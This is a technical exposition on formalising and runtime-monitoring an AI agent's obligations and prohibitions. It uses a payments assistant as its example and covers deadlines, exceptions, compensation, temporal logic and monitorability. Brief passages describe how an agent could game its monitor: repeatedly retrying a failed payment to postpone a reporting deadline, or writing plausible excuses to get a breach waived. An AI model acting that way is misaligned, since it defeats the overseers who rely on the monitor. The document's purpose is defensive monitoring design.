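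The final "∨ c" covers the case where the trigger and the deadline occur in the same state. If c and d are both "a customer complains by telephone", the formula reduces to "a complaint without an acknowledgement", which is Governatori's punctual obligation.

Some definitions also settle what happens to an open obligation when the record ends. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest (2021), in *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, assume that the deadline holds in the last state of every trace, so that no obligation is left undecided. This is reasonable for a business process that has finished, but for an agent that is still running, it would put the assistant in breach of Rule B if someone read the record at 09:10. The same error would occur if the platform closed its trace at the end of the agent's turn. A monitor for a running agent should therefore drop the assumption and report undecided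 obligations as "unknown".

### Prohibitions and repeated acts

For a prohibition, Alechina and colleagues print this formula:

¬d ∧ φ ∧ ((Y(¬φ ∧ ¬d) S (c ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬d)) ∨ c)

Under their simpler prose definition, the agent is in breach if φ is true, the trigger became true in the past, and the deadline has not become true since. The formula also requires φ to have been false since the trigger, unless the trigger holds at the moment of the act. So the formula is true for the first forbidden act after a trigger but can be false for later ones.

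Fornara and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rule that Italian libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its distribution. If one library lends it in month 3 and another in month 5, both loans are breaches under the prose definition, but only the first is a breach under the formula. The two versions can therefore give different numbers of breaches, but they always give the same result on whether a trace contains a breach, because any series of forbidden acts has a first one.

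The formula fits the principle that a breach annuls the prohibition. That principle is absurd for DVDs, because the first illegal loan would make all the others legal. Fornara and colleagues treat such a prohibition as one that many agents can violate many times. The formula φ ∧ (¬d S (c ∧ ¬d)) matches the prose and is true at every loan within the two years.

Rule A does not have this problem because its trigger, the lack of a recent approval, is a lasting condition. The trigger still holds at each unapproved transfer, so the "∨ c" makes the printed formula true every time. If an operator reworded the rule as "when an approval expires, make no transfer to that payee until the user approves it again", the trigger would be a momentary event, and a monitor using the printed formula would miss the second unapproved transfer.

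### An act in the same state as the deadline

Suppose the assistant's log rounds times to the second, and the user's first approval of Q appears in the same state as a transfer to Q. The approval ends the prohibition, so φ and d are true together.

Under the 2014 formula there is no breach, because it requires d to be false. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of tuple but a different rule for ties. It counts a forbidden act as a breach unless the deadline held in some state strictly between the trigger and the act, so the transfer to Q is a breach. All three researchers behind the 2014 paper also worked on the 2021 paper, so even the same researchers have not kept to one convention.

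The operator cannot tell from the log whether the user approved Q just before or just after the transfer. Finer timestamps or sequence numbers would show which came first. Without them, the operator has to decide which error would be worse, and when the money is hard to recover, it seems better to have a person look at the case.

Obligations are easier to handle here because both papers count a required act performed in the deadline state as compliance. A notice recorded in the same state as the 09:15 timer would therefore be on time.

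### Compliance before the trigger

Suppose a transfer fails at 09:05 and the assistant finds that the mail server is down. At 09:10 it opens an incident ticket because it can't send the notice in time. The notice deadline passes at 09:15, which triggers Rule C, and the assistant does not open another ticket.

If Rule C is non-preemptive, the assistant breaches it at 10:15, because the only ticket, at 09:10, came before the trigger. The tuple gives this result because its breach formula ignores anything before c. If Rule C is preemptive, the earlier ticket counts and there is no breach. The preemptive reading serves the operator better here, assuming the ticket is meant to bring a person in.

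Governatori's condition for preemptive obligations covers every position from the start of the trace to the deadline. An unrelated earlier action can therefore satisfy the obligation. If the required fact is only "the assistant has opened a ticket", a ticket from last week about something else would count, so the requirement has to specify the transfer.

Early compliance also depends on whether φ is an act or a lasting state. For Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, a trigger creates no obligation if φ already holds. That works for a state such as "the building is empty", since nobody needs to leave an empty building. For acts, Mellema and Dignum use a count, so a tenant who pays twice before the first rent deadline is also covered for the next one. Complying in advance makes sense for rent but not for notices of failure, because an extra notice about Monday's failure does not inform anyone of Tuesday's.

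### A trigger that recurs

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk ask what should happen when a trigger recurs while the obligation is pending. Suppose everyone must leave a building within 10 minutes of an alarm ringing. If the alarm keeps ringing, the deadline should not keep moving, so the existing obligation *blocks* a new one. If a person instead announces over a loudspeaker that everyone must leave within 10 minutes, repeating the announcement two minutes later arguably extends the deadline by two minutes, so the new obligation *cancels* the old one.

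The same choice arises when software retries a payment:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:05 | A transfer fails |
| 09:07 | An automatic retry of the same payment fails |
| 09:16 | The assistant sends a notice about the payment |

The assistant is in breach under blocking, because the notice was due at 09:15, but has complied under cancelling, because the notice was due at 09:17.

Cancelling is dangerous when the agent can cause the trigger. An assistant that retried a hopeless payment every nine minutes would never have to tell the customer it had failed, because each failure would postpone the deadline. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk rule out infinite chains of postponed deadlines, but a finite chain can still last for weeks, and a monitor cannot determine from a running trace whether the chain will end. An operator who wants deadlines to move should also set a final deadline, counted from the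 first failure.

If the two failures concern different payments, each should create its own instance of the obligation, so neither blocking nor cancelling is suitable. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* indexes each obligation by when it was triggered, so one can be violated while another is still active.

Colombo Tosatto and colleagues prove that when two periods of the same obligation overlap, a checker can settle both by evaluating one, which seems to make separate instances unnecessary. The checker evaluates the later period for an achievement obligation and the earlier one for a maintenance obligation. Their proof depends on the deadline being a condition on the state, such as "the office closes". If transfers fail at 10:00 and 15:00 and the assistant must send a report before closing time, both periods end together and the later one lies inside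 the earlier one. A report at 16:00 falls within both periods. A report at 11:00 falls only within the earlier one, so the obligation is unmet in the later period and the trace is non-compliant even though the earlier period was satisfied.

The shortcut doesn't work for Rule B, where the deadline depends on the trigger. Failures at 09:05 and 09:07 start periods that end at 09:15 and 09:17, and neither period contains the other. A notice at 09:16 falls within the later period but after the earlier one ends, so a checker that evaluated only the later period would miss a breach. Even where the shortcut works, it shows only whether the trace complies, not how many breaches occurred.

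Triggers are also hard to count with the bare tuple. Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that no conditional norm of this form can distinguish the trace s₁, s₂, s₃ from s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃. If two failed transfers produce identical states, no choice of c, φ and d can distinguish one failure from two, so the state must include the transfer's reference number.

### One act for two obligations

Azzopardi, Pace and colleagues (2022), in *On the Specification and Monitoring of Timed Normative Systems*, list overlap between obligations among the issues where anyone monitoring timed rules must choose what the rules mean. Suppose O[0,10](a) obliges an agent to do a once between times 0 and 10, and O[5,15](a) obliges it to do a once between times 5 and 15. The agent does a only once, at time 7, when both periods are open.

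If one act can serve both obligations, the agent has complied. If each obligation needs its own act, one is still unmet, and the time of the breach depends on which. If the act at time 7 counts towards O[0,10](a), the agent has until 15 to act again. If it counts towards O[5,15](a), the agent is in breach at 10, and a further act at 12 would be too late. When the acts are interchangeable, a monitor should assign each one to the open obligation with the earliest deadline, because any other assignment can produce a breach that this one would have avoided.

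The right reading depends on the act. Someone required by two rules to make sure a door is open needs to open it only once, but someone who owes two debts has to pay twice. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk give the example of a person who has two weeks to pay a 50-euro fine and receives another 50-euro fine before that time is up. They record each obligation together with its deadline and consider this sufficient for such cases. But they also require that once φ holds, the obligation to bring about φ ends for every deadline, so if φ is just "pay 50 euros", one payment clears both fines.

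Fornara and colleagues avoid this in their rule for Milan's traffic charge. A payment counts only if its stated reason is the particular entry that created the obligation. The same method works for Rule B. If transfers 1 and 2 both fail, a single notice that names both can meet both obligations.

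## Exceptions, permissions and breaches that are made good

Rule B requires the assistant to report every failed transfer within 10 minutes. Suppose the bank adds an exception for accounts under fraud investigation, because a notice might warn a criminal. At 09:05 a transfer from such an account fails, and the assistant correctly sends nothing. A monitor that still uses the original rule falsely reports a breach at 09:15.

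### How an exception removes an obligation

An exception prevents an obligation from coming into force, so the agent has nothing to breach. Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008), in *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, studied exceptions in the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for blood banks. One provision requires a blood bank to test every donation for hepatitis B, and another permits it not to test donations of source plasma. Nobody can breach a permission, so a monitor never has to check this one for compliance. The permission's only effect is to limit the testing obligation to other donations.

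An engineer can write the narrower rule by hand. For Rule B, the trigger becomes "a transfer fails and the account is not under investigation". This is the simplest solution for one exception but unwieldy for many. The full hepatitis provision has six exceptions, other provisions qualify those, and a single provision can be an exception to several rules. Dinesh and colleagues point out that the combined rule can be exponentially larger than the provisions it came from, so they keep the provisions separate and let the condition of one refer to the result of another. Their prototype, tested on 12 sentences of the regulation and randomly generated records, took 12 seconds to check 100 donations and 1,042 seconds to check 10,000. They considered this practical for short traces but wanted more incremental algorithms before using it on a running system.

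Defeasible deontic logic also keeps rules separate, and it settles conflicts between them with priorities. A rule is defeasible if its conclusion can give way to that of a stronger rule. With ⇒ for a defeasible rule and > for "takes priority over", Rule B and its exception become:

- r₁: a transfer fails ⇒ the assistant is obliged to send a notice
- r₂: a transfer fails and the account is under investigation ⇒ the assistant is permitted not to send a notice
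- r₂ > r₁

If the record contains only the failed transfer, only r₁ applies and the assistant owes a notice. If the record also contains the investigation, r₂ defeats r₁. To add another exception, the bank adds a rule and a priority without changing r₁. According to *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), a program can compute the conclusions in linear time, so doubling the rulebook should roughly double the computing time. Governatori used only 7 priorities among the 176 rules that encode the complaints section of Australia's telecommunications code.

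Whoever writes an exception also has to decide when it must hold. If the fraud team opens its investigation at 09:12, the failed transfer has already triggered the obligation, and a monitor that checks for exceptions only at the trigger will report a breach at 09:15. The bank presumably wants the exception to apply as soon as the investigation starts. The tuple of trigger, required act and deadline has no separate way to cancel an obligation, but an engineer can get the right verdict by changing the required act to "the assistant sends the notice or the account is under investigation". But the monitor then counts the obligation as met in either case, so its statistics no longer distinguish an assistant that sent the notice from one that did not have to.

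### Waivers and compensation

A waiver releases an agent from an obligation that is already in force. If the account holder tells the bank at 09:08 that no notice is necessary, the obligation ends at that moment and no breach follows. A supervisor who excuses the missing notice at 09:30, after the breach, can only lift its consequences. With compensation, the agent stays bound by the obligation, breaches it, and then makes good the breach by meeting another obligation.

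| What happens after the transfer fails at 09:05 | Breach of Rule B? | What the monitor should record |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the account was already under investigation | No | No obligation came into force |
| The account holder waives the notice at 09:08 | No | The obligation ended at 09:08 |
| A supervisor excuses the missing notice at 09:30 | Yes, at 09:15 | A breach without consequences |
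| The assistant opens an incident ticket at 09:40 | Yes, at 09:15 | A breach made good under Rule C |

A monitor that ignores exceptions and early waivers reports breaches that never happened. A monitor that ignores compensation correctly reports the breach of Rule B, but raises a false alarm if it then reports the breach as still unrepaired.

Policy languages can blur these distinctions. ODRL, a language for policies on the use of digital assets, has a category called "duty", which according to W3C's *formal semantics* may be an obligation, a condition, a consequence or a remedy. A condition is something a user must do before exercising a permission, such as paying before reading a document, while a remedy is due only after somebody breaks a prohibition. A program that treats a remedy as an ordinary obligation will require it even of users who haven't broken the prohibition.

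### When a breach counts as made good

A compensation is itself an obligation, so an agent can breach it too, and the rules may provide a further compensation for that. Governatori therefore defines compensation recursively. Let Comp(o) be the set of obligations that compensate for a breach of o. A trace makes good its breach of o if, for every obligation o′ in Comp(o), either:

1. the trace does not breach o′, or
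2. the trace breaches o′ but makes good that breach.

He calls a trace weakly compliant if it makes good every breach it contains.

For the payments assistant, Comp(Rule B) contains only Rule C. The assistant sent its notice late but opened the ticket on time, so it made good the breach of Rule B. The morning's trace is still not weakly compliant, because the transfer to payee Q breached Rule A and no rule compensates for that.

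Without a ticket, the assistant would have breached Rule C at 10:15. No rule compensates for a breach of Rule C, so the breach of Rule B would not have been made good either. If the bank added a Rule D requiring the assistant to alert a manager by 11:00 when the ticket is late, an alert at 10:30 would make good the breach of Rule C and, through it, the breach of Rule B. Governatori also offers a stricter definition that omits clause 2. Under that definition, the alert would make good the breach of Rule C but not the breach of Rule B.

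Copying either definition literally into a program causes two problems. First, if Comp(o) is empty, the condition on "every o′" holds automatically, so the transfer to Q would count as made good. Governatori plainly does not intend this, since he writes that some violations have no compensation. A program should therefore check for an empty set first. Second, he wrote the definition with finished processes in mind. At 09:20 the assistant has not yet breached Rule C, so the definition would already treat the breach of Rule B as made good, 20 minutes before the ticket exists. A monitor for a running agent should report "unknown" until the assistant opens the ticket.

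A compensating act can also come before the breach, as with the early incident ticket, where compliance depended on whether Rule C is preemptive. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) gives one formula that accepts such an act and a "reactive" formula that does not. In the paper's example, nobody may both cancel their registration for an event and collect the admission ticket, and anyone who does both must return the ticket. The reactive formula suits this rule because returning the ticket makes sense only after the breach.

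Finally, the trigger for the compensation must be an actual breach. If an engineer writes the trigger of Rule C as "ten minutes have passed without a notice", the monitor will require an incident ticket for the account under investigation, even though no notice was due. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) avoids this by requiring Oα ∧ ¬α, meaning that α is obligatory and does not hold, whereas many contrary-to-duty rules in the literature require only ¬α.

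### The fictional Privacy Act

Governatori invented a Privacy Act in which exceptions, permissions and compensation interact. In shortened form, it has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

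The Act defines personal and medical information so that they do not overlap. An organisation's conduct then falls into these categories:

| Court order? | Conduct | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any collection | Compliant |
| No | Collects neither kind of information | Compliant |
| No | Collects personal information and destroys it before accessing it | Weakly compliant |
| No | Collects personal information and does not destroy it | Non-compliant |
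| No | Collects medical information | Non-compliant |

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it makes good the breach of Section 1. But the organisation was never permitted to collect personal information, so the Section 3 prohibition on collecting medical information applied throughout, and the organisation breached it. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

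Making good a breach does not give permission after the fact. For example, suppose a policy lets an AI agent share any folder it is permitted to read. If the agent reads a folder without permission and then deletes its copy, it is still not permitted to share that folder.

### Can temporal logic express the Act?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how the facts change during a run. Gφ means that φ holds now and at every later moment, and Fφ means that φ holds now or at some later moment. LTL is attractive for operating rules because powerful tools can check its formulas automatically, but Governatori argued that it may be unsuitable for them.

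Let A be the collection of personal information, B its destruction, C a court order and D the collection of medical information. Governatori translates "A is forbidden" as G¬A, "A never happens". Since a permission is the absence of a prohibition, "A is permitted" becomes FA, "A happens at some point". The compensation in Section 2 then causes trouble, because a breach of the prohibition would be G¬A ∧ A, which is a contradiction. He gets round this with a new operator, ⊗. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some moment and ψ holds then or later. The Act becomes:

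- **N1:** ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- **N2:** C → FA
- **N3:** G¬A → G¬D
- **N4:** FA → FD

In the disputed case, A and D happen at one moment, B happens at the next, and C is never true. N1 holds because the destruction follows the collection. N2 holds because there is no court order. N3 holds because A happens, which makes "A never happens" false, and N4 holds because D happens as well. A program that checked these formulas would pass the run, although the organisation collected medical information illegally.

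Governatori adds that the paradox also arises in standard deontic logic. He traces it to the idea that an act is permitted if it occurs in at least one legal state. A state with a compensated breach is still legal in a sense, so the breach counts as permitted.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation, not in LTL. N2 means that a court order guarantees the collection of data, whereas a real order only allows it. N3 stops restricting medical information once the organisation collects personal information. Instead of translating "permitted", they write formulas for three classes of run:

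- **Fully compliant:** G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)). At every moment, the organisation has a court order or collects neither kind of information.
- **Weakly compliant:** F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G(¬C ∧ A → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D). The organisation collects personal information without an order at least once, destruction follows every such collection, and the organisation never collects medical information without an order.
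- **Violating:** F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB))). At some moment without an order, the organisation collects medical information, or it collects personal information and no destruction follows.

Every possible run satisfies exactly one of these formulas. A run is violating if the organisation ever collects medical information without an order, or collects personal information without authorisation and does not then destroy it. Any other run is weakly compliant if it includes an unauthorised collection of personal information and fully compliant if it does not. The disputed run is violating because the organisation collects medical information (D) without an order (C).

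So LTL can classify the runs correctly. Governatori had already conceded that his example defeats only one formalisation, not LTL itself. His stronger objection is that people have to work out which runs are legal before they can write matching formulas, so they do the legal reasoning themselves. The three formulas support this objection. Section 3 makes the ban on medical information depend on a permission, but the formulas mention only the court order, because Alechina and colleagues worked out by hand that the permission exists exactly when the order does. If a legislature later allowed collection with the person's consent, somebody would have to replace C with "C or consent" in all six places. In defeasible deontic logic, they would add one permission that takes priority over the ban in Section 1, and the permission to collect medical information would follow.

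Temporal logic can avoid some of this manual work. De Giacomo and colleagues use a more expressive logic related to LTL, in which one constraint can refer to the current status of another, and their software builds the monitors automatically. In their event example, anyone who pays for a registration must later collect a ticket. This constraint conflicts with a second one if a participant pays and then cancels. Neither has been violated at that point, but no continuation can satisfy both. The monitor reports the conflict at the cancellation, and a separate formula states which constraint the participant should satisfy. The other constraint still applies, and its own monitor reports a violation if the run ends without a ticket. An operator who wants a true exception has to suppress that report. The researchers implemented the method for ProM, a tool for analysing business processes, and demonstrated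 it on short invented traces.

The other weakness of the three formulas is that FB sets no deadline for the destruction. A monitor could therefore report the illegal collection of medical information at once but could never establish that the defence in Section 2 had failed. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a real rule would have a time limit, and suggest "not accessed until destroyed" as a better reading of the defence. In a tuple, the trigger would be an unauthorised collection, the required act would be destruction, and the deadline would be the first access or a fixed time after collection, such as 24 hours, whichever came first. The first access comes from the Act, but whoever writes the rule would have to choose the fixed time. As with notices about failed transfers, the monitor also has to match each destruction to a particular collection.

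### Current designs and their evidence

Real legislation combines exceptions and repairs in the same way. Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, cite Article 5 of the Act, which bans real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement "unless" it is strictly necessary for certain objectives. Under Article 20, providers of high-risk AI systems must take corrective action if they have reason to think a system does not conform to the regulation. Automated reasoning tools handled the prohibitions and repair duties the researchers encoded, but the experiments did not yet cover exceptions.

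AgenticRei, a 2026 system for AI agents in businesses, represents permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations separately. A dispensation waives an obligation in particular circumstances, and further policies determine which rule prevails in a conflict. A logic engine outside the language model applies the policies to tool calls and to messages between agents. Widely used policy engines such as Cedar and Rego decide whether to permit or prohibit a request, but they do not track what an agent must still do afterwards, such as report to the head of security. AgenticRei's developers use worked examples to show that it can express such requirements, but these examples cannot establish how often its verdicts about a live agent would be right.

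A dispensation has to exist before the breach. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, consider what an institution should do afterwards, when an agent has broken a rule on purpose. They distinguish four kinds of disobedience:

| Kind | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | Impose a sanction and audit the monitoring |
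| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Record the breach and waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post images that a platform bans, to get the ban changed | Impose a sanction and consider changing the rule |
| Trolling | A driverless car always speeds because its owner wants to flaunt their wealth | Impose a sanction and disregard the case when reviewing the rule |

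The proposed system first determines whether a breach occurred, then classifies it, then chooses the response. A "justified exception" gets the status "breached_waived", which means that the obligation still applied and the breach was waived afterwards, despite the word "exception". The breach stays on record, so an operator who sees the same waiver every week can consider rewriting the rule. If the system cannot validate the agent's justification, it normally treats the breach as a direct violation. Breaches that an agent can show to be unintentional have a separate category.

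The validation step looks weak for language models. A justification must at least be relevant, consistent with the recorded account and not contradicted by reliable evidence, and a language model can easily write an excuse that meets this standard. It would be safer to require positive evidence from a source the agent does not control, such as a call to the emergency services. Slavkovik and colleagues present a conceptual design without empirical evaluation, and acknowledge that it assumes an infallible institution.

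*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) tests exceptions, priorities and repairs together, using defeasible deontic logic to govern a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a nine-cell grid. One rule forbids the centre cell, but a green sign permits it and takes priority. If the cube enters the centre illegally, a repair duty requires the robot to move it out. In 400 runs, one version of the robot used software that rejected any action it predicted to be illegal. This robot moved the cube into the centre on 7.4% of the available occasions when the rule forbade it and 53.5% when the sign permitted it, so the exception had its intended effect.

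In another 400 runs, the researchers introduced a new rule partway through that also withdrew the green sign's permission. In 112 of these runs, the cube was already in the centre with permission, and the change put it in breach. An operator who withdraws an exception while agents are working can expect similar breaches, and may want to allow a grace period before the monitor reports them.

The repair duty was much less reliable than the exception. In the original 400 runs, the software imposed it 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. The software had misjudged the cube's position from camera images, so its logical inference was valid but started from a false premise.

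## Turning a rule into a monitor

Once an operator has fixed the trigger c, the required act φ and the deadline d, a very short program can detect a breach. Alechina and colleagues give one that remembers a single fact, whether the obligation is in force. It keeps this fact in a true-or-false variable, or flag, which starts as false. For each new state in the trace, the program takes these steps:

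1. If c is true, set the flag.
2. If the flag is set, d is true and φ is false, report a breach.
3. Otherwise, if the flag is set and φ is true, clear the flag.

Under Rule B, the failed transfer at 09:05 sets the flag. A notice at 09:12 would have cleared it. No notice came, so the flag is still set at 09:15, when d becomes true, and the program reports a breach. For a prohibition, φ and d swap roles, so the program reports a breach if φ is true while d is false, and clears the flag when d becomes true.

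The program makes a few tests per state, so its running time is proportional to the length of the trace, and it needs one flag of memory however long the trace gets. The breach formula given earlier gives the same verdicts, but a general evaluator for such formulas needs memory proportional to the length of the formula. Alechina and colleagues doubt that this difference matters in practice. A carelessly written evaluator can be far slower. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that rescans the trace for each position, so in the worst case a trace ten times as long takes a hundred times as long to check. That is tolerable for a few hours of radio traffic but not for an agent that runs for months.

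The published program needs two changes before it can monitor a running agent. It stops at the first breach, but a monitor should log the breach, clear the flag and continue. It also returns "false" if it reaches the end of the record without finding a breach, so at 09:10, with a notice outstanding, it would return the same result as on a day when every transfer succeeded.

### One record for each instance

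A single flag cannot track overlapping instances separately. If two transfers fail and the assistant reports only the second by the deadline, that report clears the flag, and the program does not detect that the assistant missed the deadline for reporting the first.

Replacing the flag with a table fixes this. Each instance gets its own row, which records the transfer's reference number and deadline. A notice closes only the matching row, and the monitor reports a breach for any row still open at its deadline. The memory the monitor needs now depends on how many rows are open at once. For Rule B, the open rows are transfers that failed in the past ten minutes and still need a notice, plus older ones whose notice is overdue.

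Each row must also identify the customer. If the table for Rule A recorded only the payee, one customer's approval of P would let the assistant pay P from another customer's account. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, notes that when a rule distinguishes between tasks, either the events must include a task identifier or each task needs its own monitor.

### Rule A for every payee

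A programmer can write such a table by hand for each rule. The alternative is to state the rule in a logic that covers data and time, and let a general-purpose engine maintain the table. LTL can express the order of events but not the minutes between them. Metric temporal logic attaches time intervals to LTL's operators. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds variables that stand for data, such as payees. In MFOTL, Rule A becomes:

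G ∀x (transfer(x) → ◆[0,24h] approve(x))

G means "at every point in the trace", ∀x means "for every payee x", and ◆[0,24h] means "at some point in the past 24 hours, including now". So whenever the assistant makes a transfer to a payee, the user must have approved that payee in the past 24 hours. The same formula covers payees who were unknown when the operator wrote it.

MonPoly, a widely used engine for MFOTL, looks for breaches, so it needs the opposite condition:

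transfer(x) ∧ ¬◆[0,24h] approve(x)

At each point in the trace, the engine searches for values of x that make this true. At 09:05 there are none, because the user approved P five minutes earlier. At 09:50 it finds x = Q. The engine needs the first half of the condition, transfer(x), because infinitely many possible payees have no recent approval and it could not list them all. With transfer(x) in front, it has to consider only the payee of the current transfer. MonPoly therefore accepts negation only in certain positions, which sometimes prevents users from expressing a property they want to check. *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History*, a 2020 paper, used MonPoly as a baseline but could express only one of its two properties in it.

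For Rule A, the engine has to store only the latest approval of each payee, and it can discard that after 24 hours. It would have to store more if the bank added a cooling-off period, so that an approval counted only when it was between 1 and 24 hours old. If the user approves P at 09:00 and again at 10:30, a transfer at 11:00 is legitimate because of the first approval. A monitor that had kept only the second would raise a false alarm. As Bollig explains, the monitor must also keep approvals that are still too recent, because they may enter the window later.

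Before starting a monitor for Rule A, the operator should also load the past 24 hours of approvals. If the monitor starts at 09:00 with an empty table, it will wrongly report a breach when the assistant pays someone the user approved the previous evening.

Rules B and C look forward from the failed transfer. With t for the transfer and F[0,10] for "at some point in the next 10 minutes", they become:

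- **Rule B:** G ∀t (fail(t) → F[0,10] notice(t))
- **Rule C:** G ∀t (fail(t) ∧ ¬F[0,10] notice(t) → F[10,70] ticket(t))

The ticket is due 60 minutes after the missed deadline, or 70 minutes after the failure. The interval for filing it starts at minute 10, which makes Rule C non-preemptive. If it started at minute 0, a ticket filed before the deadline was missed would also count.

The bounds of these intervals have to be fixed numbers. If the bank allowed 10 minutes for personal accounts and 30 for business accounts, the operator could write a formula for each. Writing a formula for every possible deadline is impractical when the deadline is calculated from the triggering event. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) has the software that records the event calculate the deadline and store it as data in the event record, so the monitor only has to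 compare two times.

### Running the rules over the trace

The table below tracks all three rules through the payments assistant's morning. Each row shows the monitor's state after it processes that row.

| Time | Event | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The user approves payee P | Approval of P stored | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| 09:05 | A transfer to P fails | Approval is 5 minutes old, so no breach | Pending, due 09:15 | Not triggered |
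| 09:15 | None; a clock wakes the monitor | No transfer to check | Breached | Pending, due 10:15 |
| 09:25 | The assistant sends the notice | No transfer to check | Breached, with the notice 10 minutes late | Pending, due 10:15 |
| 09:40 | The assistant opens a ticket | No transfer to check | Breached | Fulfilled |
| 09:50 | The assistant makes a transfer to Q | No approval of Q, so breached | Breached | Fulfilled |

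At 09:15 the monitor has to evaluate Rule B before Rule C, because the breach of Rule B is what triggers Rule C.

Without the clock, the one-flag program would miss the breach of Rule B. Its next state after 09:05 would be the notice at 09:25, when d is true because ten minutes have passed, but φ is also true. The program would treat this as an act performed exactly at the deadline and clear the flag. A monitor that compared timestamps would catch the breach when the notice arrived. But if it also dated the breach to 09:25, it would give the assistant until 10:25 to open the ticket, which is ten minutes too long.

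To illustrate the problem, Bollig describes a system that either produces an error before time 1 or produces nothing until after time 100. Silence up to time 1 proves that there was no error, but an automaton that changes state only on events cannot react to it. He concludes that a real-time monitor may need timeouts. Luvini and colleagues supply them by adding an empty observation, stamped with the current time, whenever they evaluate the rules between events. Keeping the open deadlines in order and setting a timer for the earliest takes less computation.

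Filtering out events can also cause timing errors when a rule counts events instead of minutes. Ferrando describes a monitor that requires an approval within the last six observations. If an engineer filters out some routine diagnostic events to save work, fewer observations follow the approval, and the monitor may accept an approval it would otherwise have rejected as too old.

### What an unfinished run can establish

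Luvini and colleagues avoid premature breach reports by running an ordinary true-or-false evaluator twice, first treating an outstanding response as missing and then as if it had arrived. The monitor reports a breach only if the rule fails both runs. At 09:10 Rule B fails the first run but passes the second, so the monitor returns "unknown" and waits.

A monitor can never confirm a breach of some rules. For example, suppose Rule B had no deadline and required only that whenever a transfer fails, the assistant must eventually tell the account holder. No finite record of the assistant's activity, however long, could show a breach, because the assistant could still tell the account holder later.

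A monitor cannot safely report a breach, even if the record contains failures that the assistant has not reported. The assistant could still give notice of each one, and if no further failures occurred, the run as a whole would obey the rule.

The monitor also can't safely report compliance. Even if the assistant has reported every failure so far, it could break the rule later with a failure that it never reports. Since the record was arbitrary, no finite record can establish either compliance or a breach. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives the same argument for the rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant".

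Restoring the deadline makes breaches detectable. If a transfer failed at 09:05 and a complete record shows no notice by 09:15, the assistant has breached the rule, and nothing that happens later can change that. The monitor still cannot confirm compliance with the whole rule while the assistant is running, because another transfer may fail tomorrow. But it can confirm compliance for a single failed transfer as soon as the notice arrives.

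A rule is *monitorable* if watching a run can settle whether the run obeys it, but definitions differ. Bollig's definition requires every finite record to have some possible continuation that would lead to a definite verdict. Amara and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a formula is monitorable if it is violation monitorable, satisfaction monitorable, or both. A formula is *violation monitorable* if some monitor eventually reports a violation in every run that violates the formula and in no others. It is *satisfaction monitorable* if some monitor does the same for runs that satisfy the formula.

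For example, a rule might require the assistant either to refund a customer at some point or to keep the account frozen throughout. This rule is monitorable in Bollig's sense because, from any point, a refund would establish that the rule was satisfied. But if the assistant unfreezes the account and never pays the refund, it has broken the rule, and a monitor can never report the breach because the refund might still come. An operator who wants to detect breaches should therefore check whether the rule is violation monitorable, not just monitorable.

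Amara and colleagues prove that a formula of metric temporal logic is violation monitorable if every "until" without a time limit lies inside an odd number of negations. This sufficient test also applies to "eventually φ", written Fφ, which is a special case of "until". Since "always" means "not eventually not", Rule B without its deadline can be written as ¬F(c ∧ ¬Fφ). The first F lies inside one negation and the second inside two, so the formula fails the test. Restoring the deadline gives the second F a time limit, so the test no longer applies to that F and the formula passes.

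Rules that refer only to the present and past are easier to monitor. Bollig proves that any formula of the form Gψ is monitorable if ψ is restricted in this way. Rule A has this form for any given payee, so the monitor can check each transfer for a breach as soon as it happens.

### Why a monitor should give four reports

An operator needs more than three verdicts. The verdicts apply to the rule as a whole, so Rule B stays at "unknown" until the first breach and then at "breach", whatever the assistant does next. De Giacomo and colleagues split "unknown" in two, depending on whether the run would satisfy the rule if it ended now. The operator can then tell whether a notice is outstanding, but still can't distinguish an assistant that reported fifty failures on time from one that never had a failure to report.

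A monitor should therefore keep four reports apart for each rule:

- **Not triggered:** no instance has come into force.
- **Pending:** an instance is in force and its deadline has not passed.
- **Fulfilled:** the agent did what the instance required in time.
- **Breached:** the deadline passed first.

The last three apply to individual instances, so the monitor should count instances. At the end of the morning, Rule B has one breached instance and Rule C has one fulfilled instance. For Rule A, the monitor should instead count the transfers it checked and how many were breaches, because the rule is in force for every payee without a recent approval, and the assistant will never pay most of them. That morning, it checked two transfers and found one breach.

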